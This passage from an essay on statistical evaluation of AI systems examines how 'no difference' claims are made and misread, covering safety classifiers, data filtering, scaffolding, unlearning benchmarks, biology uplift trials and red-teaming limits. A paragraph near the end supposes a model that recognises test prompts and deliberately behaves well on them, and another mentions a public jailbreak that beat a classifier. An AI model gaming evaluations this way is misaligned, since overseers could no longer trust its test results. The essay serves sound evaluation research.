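| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% (32.7 to 42.6) | 82.8% (73.8 to 88.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% (4.2 to 9.4) | 76.4% (63.7 to 84.6) |
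| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% (0 to 0) | 0% (0 to 0) |

Haiku's intervals have zero width because of the bootstrap problem described earlier. Haiku also let every toxin through, so it accepted harmless sequences only because it did no screening. Anyone claiming that a safeguard has no downside should therefore also show that the safeguard works in the same version and settings.

### Filtering the training data

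Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and reported no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Because this claim is about a training method, matching scores from one filtered and one unfiltered model would not establish it.

The paper also checked whether its models were unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests by training them further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents. Among the general benchmarks, scores improved significantly on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, and fell slightly on others. Since practice with a test format can shift general scores by itself, a small gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model may have little to do with the missing knowledge.

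Filtering is meant to reduce a model's performance in one area and barely affect it elsewhere, so researchers need to measure both. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on two biology models. Filtering made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and only a little worse for other proteins. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without filtering, because there is no unfiltered model trained in the same way, so researchers can't test the two for equivalence.

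Legitimate researchers who need the missing knowledge lose the most from data filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. Its experiments indicate that a developer could add the removed material back without training from scratch.

### Safeguards that never see the input

A safeguard can appear useless because the experiment never gave it the content it was meant to check. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested text-only classifiers on requests sent as images. Two of these classifiers blocked none of 100 harmful requests and none of 200 harmless ones, half of which resembled harmful requests. They gave the same output for all 300 because the images never reached them.

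When the requests were text, the same two classifiers blocked harmful requests 87 and 80 percentage points more often than ordinary harmless ones. A third classifier, which could read images, did about equally well in both formats, with gaps of 85 and 88 points. These controls show that the problem was in the connection between the classifier and the input. Someone who measured only false alarms on images would have found none and could have concluded that the safeguard had no drawbacks.

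### Whether scaffolding changes safety scores

Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, a program that calls the model several times, gives it tools or splits up its work. But most published safety scores come from testing the model alone. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether these scores still hold inside three scaffolds, using six leading models, four benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers.

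- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools.
- The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic, which is the same model with instructions to look for unsafe, biased or false answers.
- Map-reduce splits each question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and combines the results.

Gringras registered a margin of ±2 percentage points before collecting the data, choosing it as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Gringras adds that the models differ from one another by more than two points on every benchmark, but that is weaker support for the margin, as it was in the chatbot study described earlier.

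On average, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The 90% interval for the effect was −1.19 to −0.30 points for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 points for the multi-agent scaffold. Both intervals excluded zero but fell within the equivalence margin, so both scaffolds were significantly different from no scaffold and also equivalent to it. Neither would count as equivalent with a margin of one point. ReAct led to one extra unsafe answer in about 133, which a company with millions of users might not consider negligible.

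The results for separate benchmarks are much less reassuring. The table gives the change in points, with 90% intervals.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3), equivalent | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | +0.3 (−1.1 to +1.7), equivalent | +2.1 (+0.9 to +3.3) | +0.2 (−1.5 to +2.1) |
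| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | +0.6 (−0.1 to +1.3), equivalent | +4.1 (+3.2 to +5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench (refusing the right requests) | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to +0.3), equivalent | +6.7 (+5.0 to +8.4) |

Only four of the 12 comparisons show equivalence, and four others show drops of more than five points. ReAct passes overall mainly because fewer than a fifth of the questions come from XSTest/OR-Bench. If half had come from it, and the other benchmarks had kept their original proportions relative to each other, the average would have fallen by about 2.5 points and ReAct would have failed.

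The multi-agent scaffold's overall result also depends on losses and gains canceling. Half of the BBQ questions give too little information to answer, so "unknown" is correct, and the other half contain the answer. With the critic, models chose "unknown" on 98.6% of the first half, up from 96.8%. The 7.6-point drop must therefore come from the second half, where accuracy fell by roughly 17 points. The critic probably made the models too cautious to name a person even when the text identified one.

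The map-reduce scaffold had almost no average effect on sycophancy, and its interval extended past the equivalence margin by only 0.07 points. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on those questions with the scaffold, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. With a few more test items, the scaffold could have been judged "equivalent" even though it greatly changed both models' scores.

The intervals also treat the six models as fixed, so they support claims only about those six. ReAct's effect ranged from −2.8 points for Mistral Large 2 to +2.4 for Llama 4. Treating the six models as a sample gives a 90% interval of about −2.4 to +0.9 points for the average effect on models of this kind. That interval extends past the margin, so the study does not show that ReAct is harmless for a new model.

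Some of the large drops may come from the test rather than the model's behavior. Map-reduce usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing on the parts of a question. In a separate experiment with matched questions, Gringras found that switching from multiple choice to open-ended answers raised the score by 4.8 points on BBQ and 19.6 on sycophancy. The two formats used different scoring methods, so these gaps don't measure a change in safety either. On a test of factual recall, the format made a difference of only −1.0 point. This difference was not significant, but Gringras correctly notes that this does not establish equivalence.

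### Unlearning scores that reward small tests

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget something. TOFU (Maini and colleagues, 2024), a popular benchmark for these methods, trains a model on 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors and then uses an unlearning method to make it forget some of those authors. Ideally, the resulting model would behave like a reference model that was never trained on questions about them.

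For each question about the removed authors, TOFU divides the probability the model assigns to wrong answers by the probability it assigns to a correct one. It then compares the distributions of these ratios in the two models using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. TOFU calls the test's p-value "forget quality" and treats higher values as better.

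The null hypothesis is that the two models have the same distribution, so a model scores well on the benchmark when the test fails to detect a difference. The standard forget sets contain 40, 200 or 400 questions about the authors to be forgotten. The table shows the test results for the same observed gap, D = 0.15, at each size, if the test uses every question. The last column gives an upper 95% limit for the true gap.

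| Questions | Forget quality (p-value) | The true gap could be as large as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.0002 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The same observed gap makes the method appear to fail with 400 questions and succeed with 40, so deleting test questions could raise a method's score. Comparing scores across the three sets is also unreliable, because forgetting fewer authors means a smaller test. The smallest set provides even less evidence than its 40 questions suggest, since they concern only two authors and are unlikely to be independent.

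The simplest repair is to report D with an upper limit, as in the last column. The limit comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which holds for any distribution. For n independent questions per model it is

D + 2 × √(ln(80)/(2n)).

A smaller test now makes the result worse, as it should. Researchers could also set a margin for the gap and take as the null hypothesis that the gap is at least that large, as in the kernel tests of equivalence described earlier.

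In the OpenUnlearning project, Dorna and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning metrics on models that they knew had or had not learned the material, to see whether each metric could tell them apart. These models serve as positive and negative controls for the metric. A metric that passes this test can still mislead if researchers report it as a p-value, so unlearning studies need both a validated metric and a different way of reporting it.

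### Whether language models help novices

Developers also want to know whether a model would help an untrained person do dangerous biological work. The most direct evidence comes from randomized trials that give some people a language model and others only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and those it cites were brief or had at most ten participants.

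In a randomized trial of 153 novices, 77 were assigned to use language models plus the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The preregistered main outcome was completing a core sequence of three laboratory tasks. Four people in the language-model group did so (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

So the trial ruled out an increase of more than about 2.6 times, which would have raised the internet group's 6.6% to 17%. It had less than a 40% chance of detecting a doubling, because so few people in either group finished. A trial with this completion rate would need roughly 360 people per group, almost five times as many, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling when the models make no difference.

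Hong and colleagues recognized this problem and, after seeing the data, combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any increase was 85.5%. If the posterior is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the probability of at least a doubling is about 13%. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

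The paper concludes that language models from mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" completion of complex laboratory work, but it doesn't set a margin for what counts as substantial. The trial rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling, so it supports that conclusion only if a doubling isn't substantial. The result applies to the models tested, which ran without safety classifiers, and not to the stronger models that companies have released since.

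Counting answers instead of people can make a small trial look larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested computer-based work with 10 people from outside science and 47 with a scientific or technical background. The ten answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. All their answers came from only ten people, so a claim about novices in general has to allow for how much novices differ.

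### What zero harmful outputs can rule out

Safety tests often end with no harmful outputs at all. If the true rate of harmful outputs is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Finding 0 harmful outputs in 300 requests is consistent with a true rate of up to 1%. At that rate, a service that handled a million similar requests would produce 10,000 harmful outputs.

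Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, report a count of zero properly. They tested a system for detecting faults in simulated software and found no false alarms in 20 healthy components. They gave the exact upper limit on the false-alarm rate, 13.9%, and compared it with a 20% tolerance fixed in advance. Counting the same components under different conditions would have given 0 in 54 and lowered the limit to 5.4%, but they based the verdict on the 20 components because the 54 results were not independent.

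The same care applies to attempts to break a safeguard. When Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers, none of the 183 active participants found a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. If each person counts as one trial, the true success rate might still be as high as 1.6%. Soon afterwards the company opened an updated version to the public, and one of the 339 people who got past at least one question found a method that worked on all eight. The two tests differed in several ways, but a success rate of 0.3% is compatible with the earlier zero.

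A model may also cause little harm because it can't do much. AutoGLM 9B, in the study of phone-operating agents described earlier, had about the same rate of unsafe actions as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But when Tang and colleagues counted only the moments when an agent did something relevant, AutoGLM was safe 66.7% of the time and Gemini 85.7%.

### Harm too rare to test for

For very rare harms, even a large test with no harmful outputs says little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

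[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, seeing no failures on 138 prompts halves the odds that it is the higher rate, and seeing none on 458 cuts them to a tenth. Lower rates are harder to tell apart. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, seeing no failures on all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a standard safety test, only multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 43%.

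Halving the odds takes about 1.4/p prompts, where p is the rate of the harm. If 100,000 prompts is the practical limit, no clean result can halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody knows whether the worst biological or chemical misuse is that rare, and the paper doesn't claim that it is. If it is, testing for it requires a different method rather than a bigger benchmark of the same kind.

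A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. Suppose skilled attackers would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed attack would then divide the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to reduce the odds as much. But if the attackers would succeed 90% of the time against both models, a failed attack would not help distinguish them. Researchers therefore have to estimate both success rates, for example by trying the attack on models already known to be dangerous or acceptable.

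All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognize. Suppose a model produces harmful outputs for 1% of requests in ordinary use, but recognizes 95% of test prompts and behaves well on those. Its harm rate in the test is 0.05%, so it has an 86% chance of producing no harmful outputs in 300 prompts. If it recognized none of the prompts, that chance would be 5%. If it recognizes every prompt, it will pass a test of any length. Researchers therefore have to make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary use, or measure harm in ordinary use directly.

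## How "no difference" claims are reported and misread

In an example from the section on test items, an original model got 700 of 1,000 questions right and a compressed copy got 690. The copy's makers could describe those scores in several ways that don't mean the same thing.

| Wording | Literal meaning | Is it true here? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Lossless" | The copy gives the same output as the original for every input | No. It got 60 questions wrong that the original got right, and 50 right that the original got wrong |
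| "On par" | The difference is too small to matter in either direction | Only if differences of up to 2.7 points don't matter |
| "Negligible loss" | The copy is worse, but by too little to matter | Unknown. The copy may not be worse at all, or may have lost 2.7 points |
| "Within noise" | Chance alone often produces a gap this large | Yes, and a noisier test would make it true of larger gaps |
| "No significant difference" | A test did not rule out a difference of zero | Yes (p ≈ 0.34) |
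| "98.6% recovery" | The copy's measured score is 98.6% of the original's | Yes, but it gives no idea of the uncertainty |

The last three descriptions are true of the data, but many readers will take them as claims about the models, like the first three.

Some developers leave readers to infer that an intervention made no difference. Singh compared six model cards (the pages that describe a released model) from one publisher, all with the same kind of evidence. In three, the publisher wrote that the compressed model was as good as the original. In two, it only listed the scores side by side, and in one, it put the comparison in a table cell.

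### Counts of the mistake

The best counts of how often researchers read a non-significant result as no effect come from psychology. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021 that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the result as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly say that the study may have missed a real effect. None of the 599 stated a smallest effect size of interest. The error rate did not change significantly between 2009 and 2021, though it may still have changed.

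They defined the mistake broadly, counting softer wording such as "the groups were similar". When an article discussed several non-significant results, they coded the statement they thought best revealed its authors' understanding, and that statement was often mistaken. Three earlier studies found rates of 38%, 63% and 72%.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) breaks down the 137 statements from psychology abstracts behind the 72% figure. In 23% of them, researchers claimed that the effect was absent in the population. In 48%, they wrote only that the groups in their sample had not differed, and in 18% they correctly reported that the result was not significant. The 48% are the hardest to judge, because "the groups did not differ" may be shorthand for a test result. "Accuracy did not change" is equally ambiguous in machine learning.

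Nobody seems to have made a similar count in machine learning, where many papers contain no significance test to misread. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform other methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for significance. When tests are this rare, people are more likely to judge two methods equal just because their scores look close.

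### An audit of compression claims

Singh also audited 17 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as its original. Seven came from papers introducing compression methods, seven from official model cards or blogs, and three from vendors' documentation. Singh set the search rules and the wording that counted as a claim before calculating any results, then included every claim that met the rules. One later dropped out because its recorded quotation did not appear in the source.

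None of the remaining 16 sources stated a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches". The numbers in the other six were all measured results, such as the share of the original score that the compressed model kept.

None of the 16 released item-by-item answers for the tasks behind the claim, although three released them for other tasks. Without those answers, outsiders can't calculate churn, run a paired test or check that both models answered the same questions, however many items the developers used. When Singh collected public results for the wider survey of compressed models, some leaderboard entries compared scores from different sets of items. For a benchmark of a few thousand items, the answers would take up only a few megabytes.

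Singh could not assess five of the claims. Four lacked essential information, such as the number of items or the original model's score. Two of these are among the most cited results in the field, and their main evidence was a chart from which nobody could extract the numbers. The fifth, from the paper that introduced the AWQ compression method, used a graded score for image captions, and Singh's method handles only right-or-wrong answers.

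Ten of the other 11 evaluations had enough items for a margin of two points. Singh's item counts are too low for an equivalence test, as explained earlier, but correcting them does not change the result at two points, because these ten also met the count for a one-point margin, which is four times as high. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, used 1,838 items, fewer than the 2,010 required by Singh's formula. For a non-inferiority test, that shortfall would only lower the power from 80% to about 77%.

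An evaluation with enough items can still fail the equivalence test. Singh also had to estimate churn from similar comparisons, because none of the sources reported it. The item counts pool all the benchmarks behind a claim, so an evaluation that was large enough overall may have been too small to show equivalence on each benchmark.

Singh did the audit alone, and no second person checked the coding. Two language-model sessions extracted the details of each claim, the second without seeing the first one's output, and Singh settled the disagreements. The two sessions could easily make the same mistakes. The main findings are still fairly reliable, because it takes little judgment to see whether a source states a margin, and Singh released a script for retrieving the sources. But the 16 sources are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to give a rate for the whole field.

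### Equivalence tests that prove little

Some recent papers run an equivalence test and still draw a doubtful conclusion. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that language models fail at puzzles with many steps because they lose track of the puzzle's state, and that a preference for short reasoning can't fully explain the failures. To test this, they encouraged twelve models to reason for longer. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points, and TOST with a margin of five points showed equivalence.

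The test used three runs per condition, all with the models' randomness turned off. The runs therefore differed only because of small variations in hardware and software, so they don't show how the result would vary with different puzzles. The main task had 5,000 puzzles per condition, which would have been a much better basis for the test. But the researchers had not linked each puzzle's results under the two prompts, so they could not run a paired comparison.

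Passing TOST with a five-point margin rules out a gain of five points or more. Guo and colleagues worry that it doesn't, because five points is also the smallest gain they would expect if a preference for short reasoning were to blame. But that figure was for fine-tuning. They tested prompts that encourage longer reasoning, for which they expected a gain of more than ten points.

A true gain of slightly under five points would count as no difference under this margin, yet the paper treats some gains of that size as real. For example, telling Llama 3.1 8B how many steps each puzzle needed raised its accuracy by 3.7 points, from 18.4% to 22.1%. Guo and colleagues reasonably call their equivalence result "suggestive".

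In other cases the test is sound but the summary is misleading. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to adjust a loudspeaker's sound in response to requests such as "make it warmer". Eleven listeners rated its settings and those of GPT-4o mini, a larger model, for 30 requests on a five-point scale. The small model averaged 3.04 and GPT-4o mini 2.92, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.095). The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229, which is within a margin of ±0.25, so the paper declares "perceptual parity".

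The whole interval is above zero, so the small model is probably slightly better. With a flat prior, the probability that it is better is about 95%. Readers can't tell this from the word "parity". Stylianou and colleagues could have written that the small model was no worse than GPT-4o mini and might be up to 0.23 points better, which is more informative and more favorable to their model.

The conclusion also depends on the margin, since the test would have failed with a margin of 0.2. The paper calls its margin "predefined" but justifies it by comparing it with half the standard deviation of the same ratings. The analysis also assumes that the gap between the two models is the same for every listener and every request. If listeners differ in which model they prefer, the interval is too narrow for a claim about listeners in general.

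### Which null results get published

Some null results are hard to publish, while others are the reason a paper gets attention. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports that 74% of medical papers and 77% of social science papers from 2010 to 2025 give only significant results. Part of the reason is that researchers leave studies with large p-values unpublished, as *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* describes. In machine learning, a team whose new method only matches the baseline may have little to publish, because most papers are expected to show an improvement.

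When a team removes a component, compresses a model or adds a safeguard, the paper is interesting because the scores stayed the same. This reverses the usual incentive to find a difference, and it favors weak experiments because they are less likely to detect one.

Suppose 20 teams each test removing a component that adds one point of accuracy. Each team trains three models with the component and three without, and the scores vary as much as in the running example. About ten teams will find a significant loss and probably drop the idea of removing it. The other ten will find no significant difference, and each can write a paper saying that the component is unnecessary. Readers will see only those ten papers. If all 20 teams used TOST with a one-point margin instead, on average no more than one would wrongly find equivalence.

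This example assumes that the teams that found a loss publish nothing. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens in machine learning, so the size of the resulting bias is unknown.

### What to report

Singh proposes a five-line reporting standard for claims that two models are equivalent. Under this standard, researchers state a margin, run the paired test with that margin, report churn beside the net change, compare the number of items with the number required, and release the item-level answers.

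*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives broader advice for students writing computing papers and includes a short recipe for equivalence claims. The recipe uses a 95% interval instead of a 90% one, which makes the test stricter. It also allows a margin based on a known noise floor, which is a poor choice for the reasons given earlier. The guide's pre-submission checklist does not mention equivalence or margins, so students who use only the checklist will miss the recipe.

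Krishnamachari's general advice does fill some gaps in Singh's standard, such as deciding what counts as one independent observation and checking that the measurements work. Combining the two gives seven things to report:

1. What the claim covers: two particular models or two methods, and on which tasks.
2. The margin, the reason for it and when the team chose it.
3. The difference in its original units, with an interval.
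4. The churn, split into gains and losses.
5. The number of independent runs or items, and the number the test needed.
6. A check that the experiment could have detected a difference of about the size of the margin.
7. Where to find the item-level answers.

Suppose the makers of the compressed model at the start of this section had written, "Compression to 4 bits causes negligible degradation." With some invented details about the margin and the control, they could replace that sentence with this:

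> Compressing this model to 4 bits changed its accuracy on 1,000 English questions from 70.0% to 69.0% (90% interval for the change, −2.7 to +0.7 points). This rules out a loss of three points or more. We chose that limit before testing because a larger loss would outweigh the savings from compression. Sixty answers went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. With this many changed answers, the test needed about 760 questions. The same test detected a four-point loss in a 3-bit version. The result applies only to this compressed copy. All the answers are available to download.

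An abstract is too short for all of this, but it can still say that "4-bit compression reduced accuracy by less than three points". If the makers had chosen a two-point margin, the same data would have been inconclusive, and they would have had to say that they could not rule out a two-point loss.

### Whether margins invite gaming

A developer who has to state a margin may choose one that its product will pass. Singh's audit shows how much the choice of margin can matter, even with a registered plan. The plan set a margin of two points, but added that the audit would also use a source's own margin if it stated one. None did, so Singh at first treated the largest change each source had reported as that source's margin. That raised the number of claims with too few items from one to five. Another ruling then removed the AWQ claim, and Singh published a count of four. Ten days later, Singh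 decided that this reading of the plan was wrong and went back to two points for every claim, which returned the count to one.

But a developer who calls a difference "negligible" has chosen a margin without stating it. Reporting the margin and the interval lets readers disagree with the choice, as some might with the 0.25-point margin in the audio study.

A dated plan also lets readers see later changes, and they can trace how Singh's count moved only because Singh recorded each change. With a shared tolerance like MLPerf's, the developer doesn't choose the margin. These safeguards do little for people who read only the abstract, so the margin should appear in the same sentence as the word "equivalent".
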